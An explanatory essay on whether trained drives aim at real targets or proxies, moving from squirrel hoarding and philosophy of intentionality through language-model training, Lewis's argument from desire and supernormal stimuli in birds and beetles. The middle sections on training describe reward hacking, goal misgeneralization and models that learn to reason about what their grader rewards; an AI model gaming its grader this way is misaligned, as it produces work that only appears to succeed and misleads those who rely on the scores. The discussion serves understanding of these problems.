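# Whether trained AI objectives have real targets or only learned proxies

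## What it means for a drive to have a target

Natural selection gives animals lasting tendencies to seek or produce particular things, learning adds others over a lifetime, and machine training gives AI systems similar tendencies. All three processes keep whatever worked in past conditions, but this doesn't determine what the resulting tendencies are directed at or whether they will still work when conditions change. These questions matter in practice for AI because developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern neural network, so they train it and then find out what it tends to do.

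Call such a tendency a *drive*. The word implies no feeling. Whatever kept the drive because of its past results is the *selecting process*.

### The squirrel and the glass nut

In autumn the European red squirrel buries nuts separately across its range and eats from these stores until the next spring. Schrom's 2013 Vienna thesis, *Raumanalyse von scatter-hoarding am Beispiel von Eichhörnchen (Sciurus vulgaris) im Spätherbst*, cites 1995 work by Wauters and colleagues in which squirrels that recovered more of their stores weighed more and lived longer, and the females could raise more young.

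A squirrel can bury a nut without knowing any of this. Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, an entry in a German school encyclopedia, describes an experiment in which researchers raised squirrels in isolation on powdered food, then gave them a nut. The squirrels scraped at the ground, laid the nut down, covered it and tamped the soil, just as experienced squirrels do. An older squirrel may well know where its nuts are, since Schrom lists studies in which hoarding animals, including squirrels, used memory and smell to find their stores, but squirrels don't need that knowledge to bury nuts.

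The zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956) reported in *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen* that inexperienced squirrels took an interest in any object up to the size of a walnut that they could pick up and turn in their paws. They gnawed wooden cubes and dummy nuts made of wood, glass and cardboard, though they dropped the cubes sooner. Most of this stopped with experience, but even experienced squirrels could not resist glass nuts, and tame ones regularly stole Christmas tree ornaments and hid them like nuts.

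The *cue* is the detectable feature that sets off or satisfies a drive. For a hoarding squirrel, it is roughly a nut-sized object that turns well in the paws. The *benefit* is the effect for which the selecting process kept the drive, which for hoarding is food in winter. The *satisfier* is whatever in fact fulfils or quiets the drive, whether or not it brings the benefit. A real nut provides all three, while a glass ornament has the cue and seems to satisfy the drive once hidden, but provides no food. Squirrels have no *intended goal*, because that term refers to what the designers of an AI system wanted it to pursue, and evolution has no counterpart to it.

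*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a web supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a plausible explanation for why selection would leave an animal with such a crude trigger. A squirrel that hoarded in order to pass on its genes would need a brain that links winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain existed. An instinct to hide nuts was far more likely to arise by mutation.

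Animals also respond to the season through a cue. Black-capped chickadees, small North American birds, hoard more as the days grow shorter, according to *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*. The Open University's *The physiological and behavioural levels* points out that day length follows the same pattern every year, while temperature, another possible cue, varies a great deal. Short days don't harm the birds, but they have coincided with winter for a very long time. This makes them a *proxy*, which is something that went together with the benefit, or with a designer's intended goal, in past conditions but may not in new ones.

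### Three questions in one word

A question about a drive's target may be asking what the drive is about, whether anything exists that would satisfy it, or whether that thing is what the selecting process or the designer was after. Natural selection has no aims, so in its case "was after" is shorthand for the effect that explains why the trait is there, which philosophers of biology call the trait's function. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Likewise, the squirrel's drive still has the function of storing food when the squirrel hides a glass ball.

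That squirrel's drive clearly has a satisfier, which is clearly not food. It is harder to say what the drive is about. It may be about nuts, in which case the squirrel has made a mistake, much like the person in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. (The philosopher Robert Cummins uses "target" more narrowly. In this example, the target is the paper, and the content of the representation is *cat*.) Or the drive may be about nut-shaped things that turn well, in which case the squirrel has made no mistake. Philosophers disagree about what would settle this.

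Conversely, a drive can achieve its designer's goal even when its own target doesn't exist. In one of Aesop's fables, a dying farmer tells his sons that treasure is buried in his vineyard. They dig up the whole vineyard and find nothing, but the loosened soil produces an excellent crop, which is what their father wanted. The sons' search was about gold even though there was none.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses the story of King Midas to introduce *reward hacking*, which in AI means getting a high score by a route that does not do the task as intended. In Van Roy's telling, Midas words his wish wrongly, and everything he touches turns to gold, including his food and his daughter. The wish has a clear target and comes true exactly as worded, but the king never wanted the result.

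Short days, glass balls, sweet tastes and clicks on a thumbs-up button can all be proxies, and they all exist. Calling something a proxy describes how it relates to something else, so a drive's target can be both real and a proxy. Asking whether a drive has a real target or only a proxy is therefore natural but unhelpful.

Designers also don't always separate the real goal from a proxy for it. They often express what they want as a reward function, a rule that assigns scores to behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that these functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means, which depends on their beliefs about what leads to what. A designer who holds a mistaken belief of this kind has put a proxy into the reward function before training begins.

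Biologists and AI researchers have names for some of the ways a drive can fail to bring its benefit or achieve its intended goal. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. An *evolutionary mismatch* occurs when a trait that evolved under past conditions no longer brings its benefit because conditions have changed. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

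### Objects of thought that need not exist

Philosophers have long puzzled over how people can look for something that is not there, as the farmer's sons did. Franz Brentano (1838–1917) held that mental states are directed at objects and that merely physical things are not. Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), restated the idea as a test on sentences. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" can be true even if there were no honest men, but "Diogenes sat in his tub" cannot be true if there was no tub. Likewise, a horse can desire to be fed and go unfed, but it cannot eat oats that are not there.

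By Chisholm's first criterion, a simple sentence is *intentional* if it names or describes something and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it does not. "Intentional" is the philosophers' word for this directedness and has no special connection to intending. So the fact that somebody wants a thing is not, by itself, evidence that the thing exists or that the desire is a delusion. Any argument from a desire to the existence of its object needs a further premise about where desires of that kind come from.

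A relation needs two things that exist, but when Diogenes looks for an honest man, there may be no such man. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano eventually came to regard directedness as merely similar to a relation. He also later rejected non-existent objects, and Chisholm denied that talk of intentionality was meant to give the missing object some kind of existence inside the mind.

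Another of Chisholm's criteria is even more relevant to drives. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but it does not follow that people knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Wanting works the same way. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. Similarly, a squirrel can seek a nut without seeking winter food, even if the nut is its winter food. A drive can therefore be about the cue and not the benefit, or the reverse, even if the two always occur together.

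Chisholm was wary of describing machines in mental terms. We can replace the claim that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12 with a description of which keys produce which slip of paper, without losing any meaning. It is much less obvious that we can always do the same for claims about what an AI system wants, and defining a drive as a tendency doesn't settle whether we can.

### How developers train a language model

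A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually set the weights in three broad stages, though they vary and mix these stages.

The longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. For each token in an enormous collection of writing, the network assigns some probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, and the training program computes a penalty of $-\log p$, which is small when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is near 0. Gradient descent then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the penalty and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue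 almost any kind of text, including text about AI systems and how people train them.

A good predictor of text is not yet a useful assistant. Developers commonly train it next on sample answers, and then on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers train a separate network, the *reward model*, to score answers. In the usual method the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ have to fit the people's choices through the formula

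$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a large gap means near certainty. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In the remaining stage, a program scores the model's work. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer or writes software that has to pass a set of tests, and it earns a high score if it succeeds. Developers can therefore run huge numbers of attempts without a person reading each one. Anything that scores a model's work, whether a reward model, an automatic test or an evaluator, is called a *grader*.

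### Being shaped by reward and wanting it

*Reward* is the number that training uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to it. In the simplest version of the methods that developers use on language models, called policy-gradient methods, the model gives an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the grader returns a reward $R$, and the training program changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

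Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to raise that probability, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward for that request, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Reward enters only as a multiplier in the training program, and the network ordinarily never receives it as input.

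In the influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system in ways that increase reward does not necessarily make it try to get reward. He defined a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. He then described a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise trash and pick it up. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button, because its decisions so far have depended on trash and pressing the button would turn it into a system that no longer puts trash away.

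Turner argued that training favours equally everything that always accompanied reward. He was answering the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, and that a system which wants reward will get the most. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place holds the only red object around, the same training favours reaching the place and reaching red objects. As in Chisholm's point about Eisenhower, a drive toward a clean floor need not be a drive toward the rewarded state, even if the clean floor is the rewarded state.

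This argument weakens some pessimistic claims as well as some complacent ones. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* correctly notes that human feedback does not clearly distinguish doing what helps people from doing what makes people say they were helped. It also claims that current models are in practice learning the second. That claim needs evidence from how models behave, because a training record that fits both goals equally well cannot show which one they learned.

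Turner's conclusion has limits, several of which he stated himself. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward, provided they take every possible situation into account. Turner gave the example of a drug on the far side of the world. Such an algorithm would eventually lead its learner to cross the globe and take the drug, but a real learner never tries most of what it could do. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the exchange. In 2023 Turner added in a note that his essay addresses policy-gradient methods that work without a learned model of the environment. He also expected trained systems to care about reward somewhat, as a weaker and secondary matter.

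The most serious gap concerns language models. The trash robot starts out with no notion of reward, so training has none to strengthen. A language model has read about reward, graders and tests before its first reinforcement-learning task, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that situation. In his account, a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be strengthens that thought, and becomes a little more the kind of person who acts for reward. By the same logic, if a model works out what its grader is likely to favour, answers accordingly and scores well, the update can strengthen that reasoning along with the answer. The result would be *reward-seeking*, behaviour that depends on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers have since found this behaviour in some models.

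## The argument that every natural desire has a real object

The writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1898–1963) argued from ordinary desires such as hunger that natural desires have real objects. Williams, in *C.S. Lewis as a Central Figure in Formulating the Theistic Argument*, traces similar arguments back to Boethius in the sixth century and Pascal in the seventeenth, but credits Lewis with most of the current interest. Lewis was arguing for heaven, but his argument rests on a general claim about natural drives that people can assess whatever they think about heaven.

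Lewis started from a longing he called Joy. Holyer (1988), in *The Argument from Desire*, describes it as an intense, unsatisfied desire that is nevertheless more desirable than any satisfaction. Music, a landscape or a memory could set it off, but Lewis found that none of them satisfied it.

In *The Weight of Glory and Other Addresses*, Lewis (1949) answered the objection that being hungry does not prove that we have bread. He agreed that a hungry man may starve on a raft in the Atlantic, but argued that the man's hunger does show that he comes from a race that repairs its body by eating, in a world that contains things to eat. Likewise, Lewis did not think his desire for paradise proved that he would enjoy it, but thought it "a pretty good indication that such a thing exists".

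Kreeft's *The Argument from Desire* quotes a shorter statement from Lewis's *Mere Christianity*. Lewis notes that babies feel hunger and there is food, and that ducklings want to swim and there is water. If he found in himself a desire that nothing in this world could satisfy, he wrote, the most probable explanation was "that I was made for another world". Lewis never set this out as a formal argument, but philosophers have since done so in several ways that depend on quite different assumptions.

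### The deductive form

Kreeft's version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every natural, innate desire corresponds to a real object that can satisfy it.
2. We have a desire that nothing in time, nothing on earth and no creature can satisfy.
3. Therefore something beyond time, earth and creatures exists and can satisfy this desire.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The first premise would be false if it covered all desires, since people can long to visit Oz. Kreeft therefore restricts it to innate desires, such as those for food, drink, sex, sleep, knowledge, friendship and beauty. These come from our nature and everybody has them, whereas artificial desires come from society, advertising or fiction and vary from person to person. We also tend to recognise a state of lacking what we innately desire, so English has the word "sleeplessness" but not "Ozlessness". Some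 artificial desires are for things that exist, such as sports cars, but according to Kreeft, nobody has ever found an innate desire for something that does not exist.

The philosopher John Beversluis criticised Lewis's argument in his 1985 book *C. S. Lewis and the Search for Rational Religion*. One of his objections was that every desire has an object only in the grammatical sense. We use the word "desire" correctly only when we can say what the desire is for, but being able to say this doesn't show that the object exists.

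Holyer replies that Lewis was making more than a point about grammar. Lewis had once taken Joy to be a desire for the experience of Joy itself, and he later concluded that it was a desire for something outside his own mind. Holyer concedes that some desires seem to be for states of mind, as when people get drunk or seek peace of mind, but he thinks the argument only needs Joy not to be one of them. Holyer is probably right about what Lewis meant, but his reply doesn't show that the object of Joy exists. Diogenes was also looking for something outside his own mind when he searched for an honest man, and his search didn't show that there was one.

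Beversluis also asked how Lewis could know that every natural desire has a real object before knowing that Joy has one. No survey of desires could establish the universal premise without including Joy, and anyone who already knew that Joy had an object would not need the argument. Kreeft answers that this objection would rule out all deduction. We know that all humans are mortal without checking every human, because we understand that anything with an animal body can die. That reasoning works for mortality, but Kreeft doesn't identify a similar connection between a desire being innate and its object existing. Reppert (2009), in *The Bayesian Argument from Desire*, is sympathetic to Lewis but asks whether Kreeft's answer amounts to more than "We just know".

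Aristotle's maxim that nature makes nothing in vain would connect natural desires to real objects. Lewis relied on it in *The Pilgrim's Regress*, where he compared Joy to the Siege Perilous, a chair in King Arthur's castle in which only one person could sit. If nature makes nothing in vain, he wrote, the one who can sit in the chair must exist. Beversluis thought Lewis had assumed a metaphysical theory of desire without acknowledging it. Reppert notes that the maxim may presuppose a purposeful universe, and therefore God, which would make the argument circular. He also mentions the human appendix, which he took to have no use today.

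Williams suggests a weaker reading, on which we should assume that natural things do not exist in vain until someone shows otherwise. This makes the maxim a rule about who has to produce evidence, so a good explanation of Joy that did not require a real object would count against the maxim. Williams also argues that human life would be absurd if nothing could satisfy its deepest desires, and that it is not absurd. He treats the belief that life is not absurd as needing no further support. In a review of the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's *God and the Reach of Reason*, Lovell (2007) reports that Wielenberg is willing to accept the absurdity. Lovell thinks this version of the argument might still persuade an agnostic. However, the bleakness of a conclusion is not evidence that it is false.

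### The inductive form

Holyer concedes that the deductive argument fails and rebuilds it as an induction. We know from experience that food satisfies hunger, and we know similar things about other natural desires. If most natural desires have objects that satisfy them, and Joy is a natural desire, then Joy probably has one too. This avoids the circularity because nobody has to know in advance whether Joy has an object. The induction does assume that the known desires are a fair sample and that Joy resembles them.

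Holyer has good answers to some of Beversluis's other objections. One objection is that many people never get enough food. Holyer replies that the claim is about types of desire, so it is enough that food exists and satisfies hunger in general. Beversluis also argued that if Sam is hungry again four hours after breakfast, this does not prove that he never wanted food, so music's failure to satisfy us fully should not prove that we never wanted music. Holyer replies that Lewis was instead claiming that music can satisfy some desires while leaving Joy unsatisfied. He concedes that the evidence for this is mostly people's own experience and the testimony of others. He adds that the argument may even become one against God's existence to the extent that someone's experience contradicts Lewis's claim.

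Showing that Joy resembles the other desires is harder. *God and the Reach of Reason*, another review of Wielenberg's book, published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, endorses his objection that food, sex and sleep belong to the natural world, while the supposed object of Joy does not. The reviewer adds that if all known burglars have received less than ten years in prison, we should not expect the same for a murderer, although both are criminals. Holyer thinks such differences weaken the argument but do not destroy it.

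A worse problem is that the same list of desires gives no more support to Lewis's generalisation than to the generalisation that natural desires have objects *in the natural world*. If the second is true, Joy either has an earthly object or is not a natural desire.

McPherson's *Deep desires* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that the desire for God is innate, although he aims to explain a theistic way of life, not to attack it. A newborn can desire nourishment, rest and affection, but it seems strange to say that a newborn desires to be at one with God. That desire requires a complex concept, which people acquire with a language and an upbringing. McPherson allows that it may be a developed form of innate desires for security, rest or affection. If the desire for God is not itself innate, Kreeft's first premise does not apply to it. McPherson also leaves open the possibility that our deepest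 desire is for something that does not exist.

A defender can reply that Joy is a desire for God that people do not recognize as one. McPherson quotes Thomas Aquinas's observation that knowing that someone is approaching is not the same as knowing that Peter is approaching, even if it is Peter. Similarly, a person might have a vague innate longing that only God would satisfy, without knowing this. But the vaguer the longing is, the harder it is to rule out that company, safety or rest would satisfy it. A longing simple enough to be innate may have no particular object, because a longing for something beyond the world seems to require concepts.

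### The Bayesian form

Lewis wrote of the "most probable explanation", and Christian Research Institute's *Made for Another World* accordingly reads him as arguing to the best explanation of Joy. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this more precise. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that God exists and $D$ the fact that people have a longing that nothing on earth satisfies. Then

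$$P(G \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(D \mid G)\,P(G) + P(D \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

This version requires no premise about all natural desires. The longing is evidence for God as long as it is more likely to arise if God exists than if God does not.

Reppert imagines someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that God exists. He puts the probability of the longing at 0.9 if God exists and at 0.7 if we don't know whether God exists. The result is $0.9 \times 0.5 / 0.7$, or about 0.64. The 0.7 is an average over both possibilities, so Reppert's numbers imply that the longing would have a probability of 0.5 if there were no God. Changing only that last number gives these results:

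| Probability of the longing if there is no God | Probability of God, given the longing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 |

How strongly the longing supports the existence of its object depends on how much rarer the longing would be in a world without that object. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 0.001, and who puts the probability of the longing at 0.9 if its object exists and 0.5 if it does not, ends up at only about 0.0018.

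One question is how likely the longing would be if its object did not exist. Reppert expects desires that don't directly promote survival to lose out to desires for food, shelter and power, though he allows that they could arise as by-products of something useful. Wielenberg suggests that the longing was itself useful. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that the longing, or Joy, prevents people from finding lasting contentment in earthly things, and that this discontent can benefit them in the long run. Williams quotes his suggestion that restless early humans might have outcompeted complacent ones. Because Joy has no clear object, it might also have led them to pursue sex, power and adventure, which helped them reproduce. Joy would then resemble the search for gold in Aesop's vineyard, where the sons found no gold but their digging improved the harvest.

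Williams objects that restless people might equally have done worse, that Wielenberg covers only two features of Joy, and that Wielenberg explains why Joy would spread but not how it first appeared. The first objection is fair, since Wielenberg is speculating about what might have helped people long ago. The last is weaker, because natural selection always works on variation that arose in some other way, for hunger as much as for Joy.

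*Did C. S. Lewis's Natural Desire for Joy Show the Supernatural Reality* (2024), a blog post on evolution and religion, draws on the theory that religious experience is a by-product of mental abilities for detecting other agents, such as animals and people. On this theory, these abilities are oversensitive, so people also detect spirits. A reader rightly commented that this does not explain Joy, which seems different from believing in spirits.

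None of these explanations is well established, but they still weaken the argument, because any plausible way for the longing to arise without its object raises the number in the left-hand column of the table. Lovell, who defends Lewis on several other points, calls Wielenberg's account "fairly plausible". The Bayesian form is the most defensible of the three, but nobody knows the number that determines its strength.

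### What selection does show

Another comment under *Did C. S. Lewis's Natural Desire for Joy Show the Supernatural Reality* restates Lewis's premise in evolutionary terms. The commenter argues that if natural selection built a desire into human nature, our ancestors must have encountered its object and benefited from acquiring it. Since nobody encountered the object of Joy in our evolutionary past, the commenter concludes that something other than selection must have produced Joy. This version improves on "nature makes nothing in vain" because it explains how a desire would become connected to its object. But a simple model shows that it is still too strong.

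Suppose that some animals in a population inherit a drive to act in a certain way when they meet a cue, while others do not. Acting on the drive has a cost $c$ in energy, time or danger. With probability $p$ it also brings a benefit $b$. If we measure the cost and the benefit in expected offspring, then selection favours the drive when

$$p\,b > c$$

For example, let the cost be 1, the benefit 20 and the probability 0.1. The average benefit is 2, which is greater than the cost, so the drive tends to spread even though it fails nine times out of ten.

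We can also reason backward from a drive we find today. If we know that selection kept it for its effects, we can infer that acting on it had a net benefit, on average, for the animal's ancestors. We can't infer that any particular attempt will succeed, or that acting on the drive still has a net benefit, since $p$ was the probability in the surroundings where the ancestors lived.

In the inequality, $b$ is the benefit, which may not be what the animal seems to want. The object of the drive does not appear. The ancestors must have obtained the benefit, but they need not have encountered the object. The commenter's argument therefore fails, because selection could have produced Joy even if nobody has ever encountered its object, as long as pursuing that object led to something useful.

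The inference also depends on knowing that selection kept the drive for its effects. A drive that spread by chance or as a by-product of another trait might never have brought any benefit of its own.

Reppert asks us to imagine creatures that have sexual desires but reproduce asexually. He suggests that biologists would be shocked and would take the desires as evidence that sex was at least possible or had some biological use. Some species of whiptail lizard come close to this case. They are all female and reproduce without males, yet they still court and mount one another. These species descend from lizards with two sexes, so their behaviour is good evidence that their ancestors mated, but it would be a mistake to infer that males of their species exist.

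### Why hunger is a poor guide

Hunger fits Lewis's premise unusually well because the thing an animal seeks, the thing that satisfies it and the thing that benefits it are nearly always the same. Selection supports Lewis's conclusion that a hungry man comes from a race that repairs its body by eating. Lewis could also safely conclude that the man lives in a world with things to eat. Animals starve within weeks or months without food, so a living animal's ancestors must have been eating until very recently, which is strong evidence that food is still available.

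Other drives can be satisfied without producing the benefit they evolved for. Selection kept sexual desire because it led to offspring, but sex with contraception can satisfy the desire without producing any. Lewis was right that there is such a thing as sex, but sex is what satisfies the desire, not the benefit that led selection to keep it. Similarly, a squirrel buries a nut months before it needs the food, so burying a glass ornament instead can satisfy the drive without any immediate penalty.

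The way people compile the usual list of natural desires also biases it. We name many desires after their objects, so a desire with a familiar object is easy to list. A persistent craving that nothing satisfies might have no name, or people might regard it as a mood or an illness. Holyer defines a natural desire partly as one that is not pathological. If we then treat cravings without objects as pathological, we exclude the counterexamples by definition.

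Kreeft's challenge to find an innate desire for something that does not exist is therefore harder to meet than it should be. Holyer himself mentions the desires for perfection and immortality as possible exceptions. A believer can answer that heaven satisfies the desire for immortality, but the argument was supposed to establish that heaven exists.

A fairer test would start with a drive and vary the objects available, without assuming that the animal will choose the natural one. Biologists have done this with nesting birds, some of which abandon their own eggs for larger, more brightly marked fakes.

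## Birds that prefer false eggs: supernormal stimuli

A herring gull that finds an egg just outside its nest rolls it back in. Biologists can therefore put one dummy egg beside a nest to see whether the bird retrieves it, or two to see which it chooses. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen began studying these gulls with physical models in the 1930s.

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour is a response to only a few features of an object, never to the whole object. He called these features sign stimuli. In experiments by the ornithologist David Lack, for example, European robins defending a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown. In Tinbergen's experiments, male sticklebacks (small fish) attacked crude models with red bellies much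 more than even very lifelike models without red.

If an animal responds to only a few features, a biologist can make an object that has more of those features than any natural one.

### Eggs

In 1938 Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how greylag geese roll stray eggs back to the nest. A gigantic egg also set off this movement, according to *Summary classic ethology*, a chapter summary from an online psychology textbook. Tinbergen and his students later made plaster eggs of many sizes and patterns, and found that most of the birds they tested preferred eggs larger, more strongly coloured and more boldly marked than their own. Some small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples tried to sit on a black-spotted, bright blue dummy so large that they kept sliding off.

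The most thorough experiments were on herring gulls. According to the University of Groningen, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred false eggs, including square and glass ones, and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, reports that the Groningen group studied the gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, offering them pairs of false eggs to choose between.

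Delius (1984) summarises the results in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the monograph that came out of this work. The gulls became more likely to retrieve an egg as its size increased from half to twice the normal length. They also had a weaker preference for eggs of normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest dummies. The gulls preferred green eggs to brown ones, although their own eggs are mostly brown, and they preferred many small, dark speckles on a pale background. One dummy was green, densely covered in dark speckles and 50% larger than a real egg, and the gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs.

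This result is more impressive than it sounds, because dummies that imitated real eggs did worse than real eggs. Delius thought the researchers had not explained why the imitations did worse. Presumably real eggs have some attraction that the imitations lacked, so the green dummy won despite lacking it too.

The University of Groningen's popular account differs in describing the gulls as caring about shape and size but hardly at all about colour or dots. Delius's summary is more detailed and probably more reliable. He also reports that the gulls' preferences were partly learned. After incubating an unusual dummy egg, gulls preferred to retrieve that kind, unless it conflicted with one of their stronger preferences.

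The tests suggested that size, shape, colour and speckling each add separately to an egg's attraction. If so, the most attractive egg combines the best value of every feature, and it may be one that no gull has ever laid.

### The chick and the banded rod

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen describes an early test by Friedrich Goethe in which two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red spot and 26 times at one whose spot was painted yellow. Tinbergen then tested chicks on cardboard heads with spots of various colours, and his results became a textbook example of instinct.

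The textbook version of the experiment was tidier than the data. When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind his data sheets and cardboard models, which eventually came to the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate. Ten Cate found that Tinbergen's accounts of the experiment drifted further from the original data over the years. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, tells this story on a blog and reproduces the abstract of his essay about it.

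In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen later decided that this was his own mistake, because he had shown the red-spotted head more often than any other and the chicks had lost interest in it, so he corrected the figures. According to a news report reprinted in the photo journal *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he based the correction on a separate comparison of red and black, and his books of 1951 and 1953 no longer mentioned the correction.

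*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) tested Tinbergen's finding by running the experiment twice with replicas of his models. When the researchers showed the red-spotted head more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, red was not the chicks' favourite. When they showed every head equally often, red came first and the other colours kept their order. The chicks' preference for red is therefore real, although Tinbergen had not demonstrated it in the way he later described.

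This replication concerned the natural red spot. The supernormal stimulus came from a later experiment, in which Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) found that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, although the rod looks very little like a gull.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated this on a closely related species. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that they had never seen a parent, and gave each of them the rod and a card model of an adult's head. They pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds on average, and at the head 17.1 times. In another experiment, with 22 chicks, she gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time:

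| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and a yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Banded rod | 20.9 |

The four separate gains over the ordinary head total about 11 pecks, close to the rod's gain of 10.5. This fits the idea that the effects of features add up, as they seem to for eggs.

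In her next experiment, Ross-Smith gave the head three of the rod's features at a time. This time the chicks pecked at the ordinary head almost as often as at the rod (20.1 and 22.0 times), a difference that could easily be due to chance. She suggests that seeing so many attractive models made the chicks peck more at everything. The rod's advantage therefore seems to depend on what else a chick has just seen, much as the advantage of red did in Leiden. Hailman studied another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* and found no clear advantage for a long, thin bill over a standard one.

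What the rod exaggerates is also unclear. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where it looks narrow and the spot looks long. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of a head seen from below, which did no better than the side view. The chicks may instead treat the rod as food, since worms and small fish can also be thin, reddish and ringed, and in that case the rod would be an exaggerated worm rather than an exaggerated parent. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peeped at model heads but were relatively quiet when pecking at rods. Ross-Smith found some support for the food explanation in the chicks' choices of food, but she could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how their nervous systems work.

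### Beetles and beer bottles

The best-known supernormal stimulus for insects arose by accident. In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were at Dongara in Western Australia, where male jewel beetles were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Two males landed on a discarded beer bottle and tried to mate with it, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

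The two men then laid four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed him. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) adds that one male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals, and that the bottles had long been dry, so the beetles weren't after beer. Ants killed other males. Rentz told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

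Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the beetles were responding to the colour of the glass and to its small bumps, which reflected light much as a female's pitted wing cases do. This is plausible, but four similar bottles cannot show which feature mattered. The test also did not give males a choice between a bottle and a female. Their persistence suggests that the bottle was a stronger stimulus than a female, but they may have mistaken it for one. The evidence for a true supernormal response is better for gulls' eggs, because the gulls could choose a real egg.

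### Why a response can peak where no natural object lies

Psychologists found a similar effect, called *peak shift*, in animals that learn by reward. Suppose a rat gets food for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not for responding to a 950-hertz one. After training, the rat responds most to a tone somewhat above 1,000 hertz, although such a tone has never brought it food.

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence explained it as the result of two tendencies. Rewarding one stimulus builds up a tendency to respond, which spreads to similar stimuli. Withholding reward from another stimulus builds up a tendency to hold back, which also spreads. The animal's response is the first tendency minus the second. With bell-shaped curves for both, the response to a stimulus $x$ is

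$$f(x) = e^{-(x-a)^2/2s^2} - k\,e^{-(x-b)^2/2s^2}$$

where $a$ is the rewarded stimulus, $b$ is the unrewarded one, $s$ measures how widely the tendencies spread, and $k$ is the strength of the tendency to hold back.

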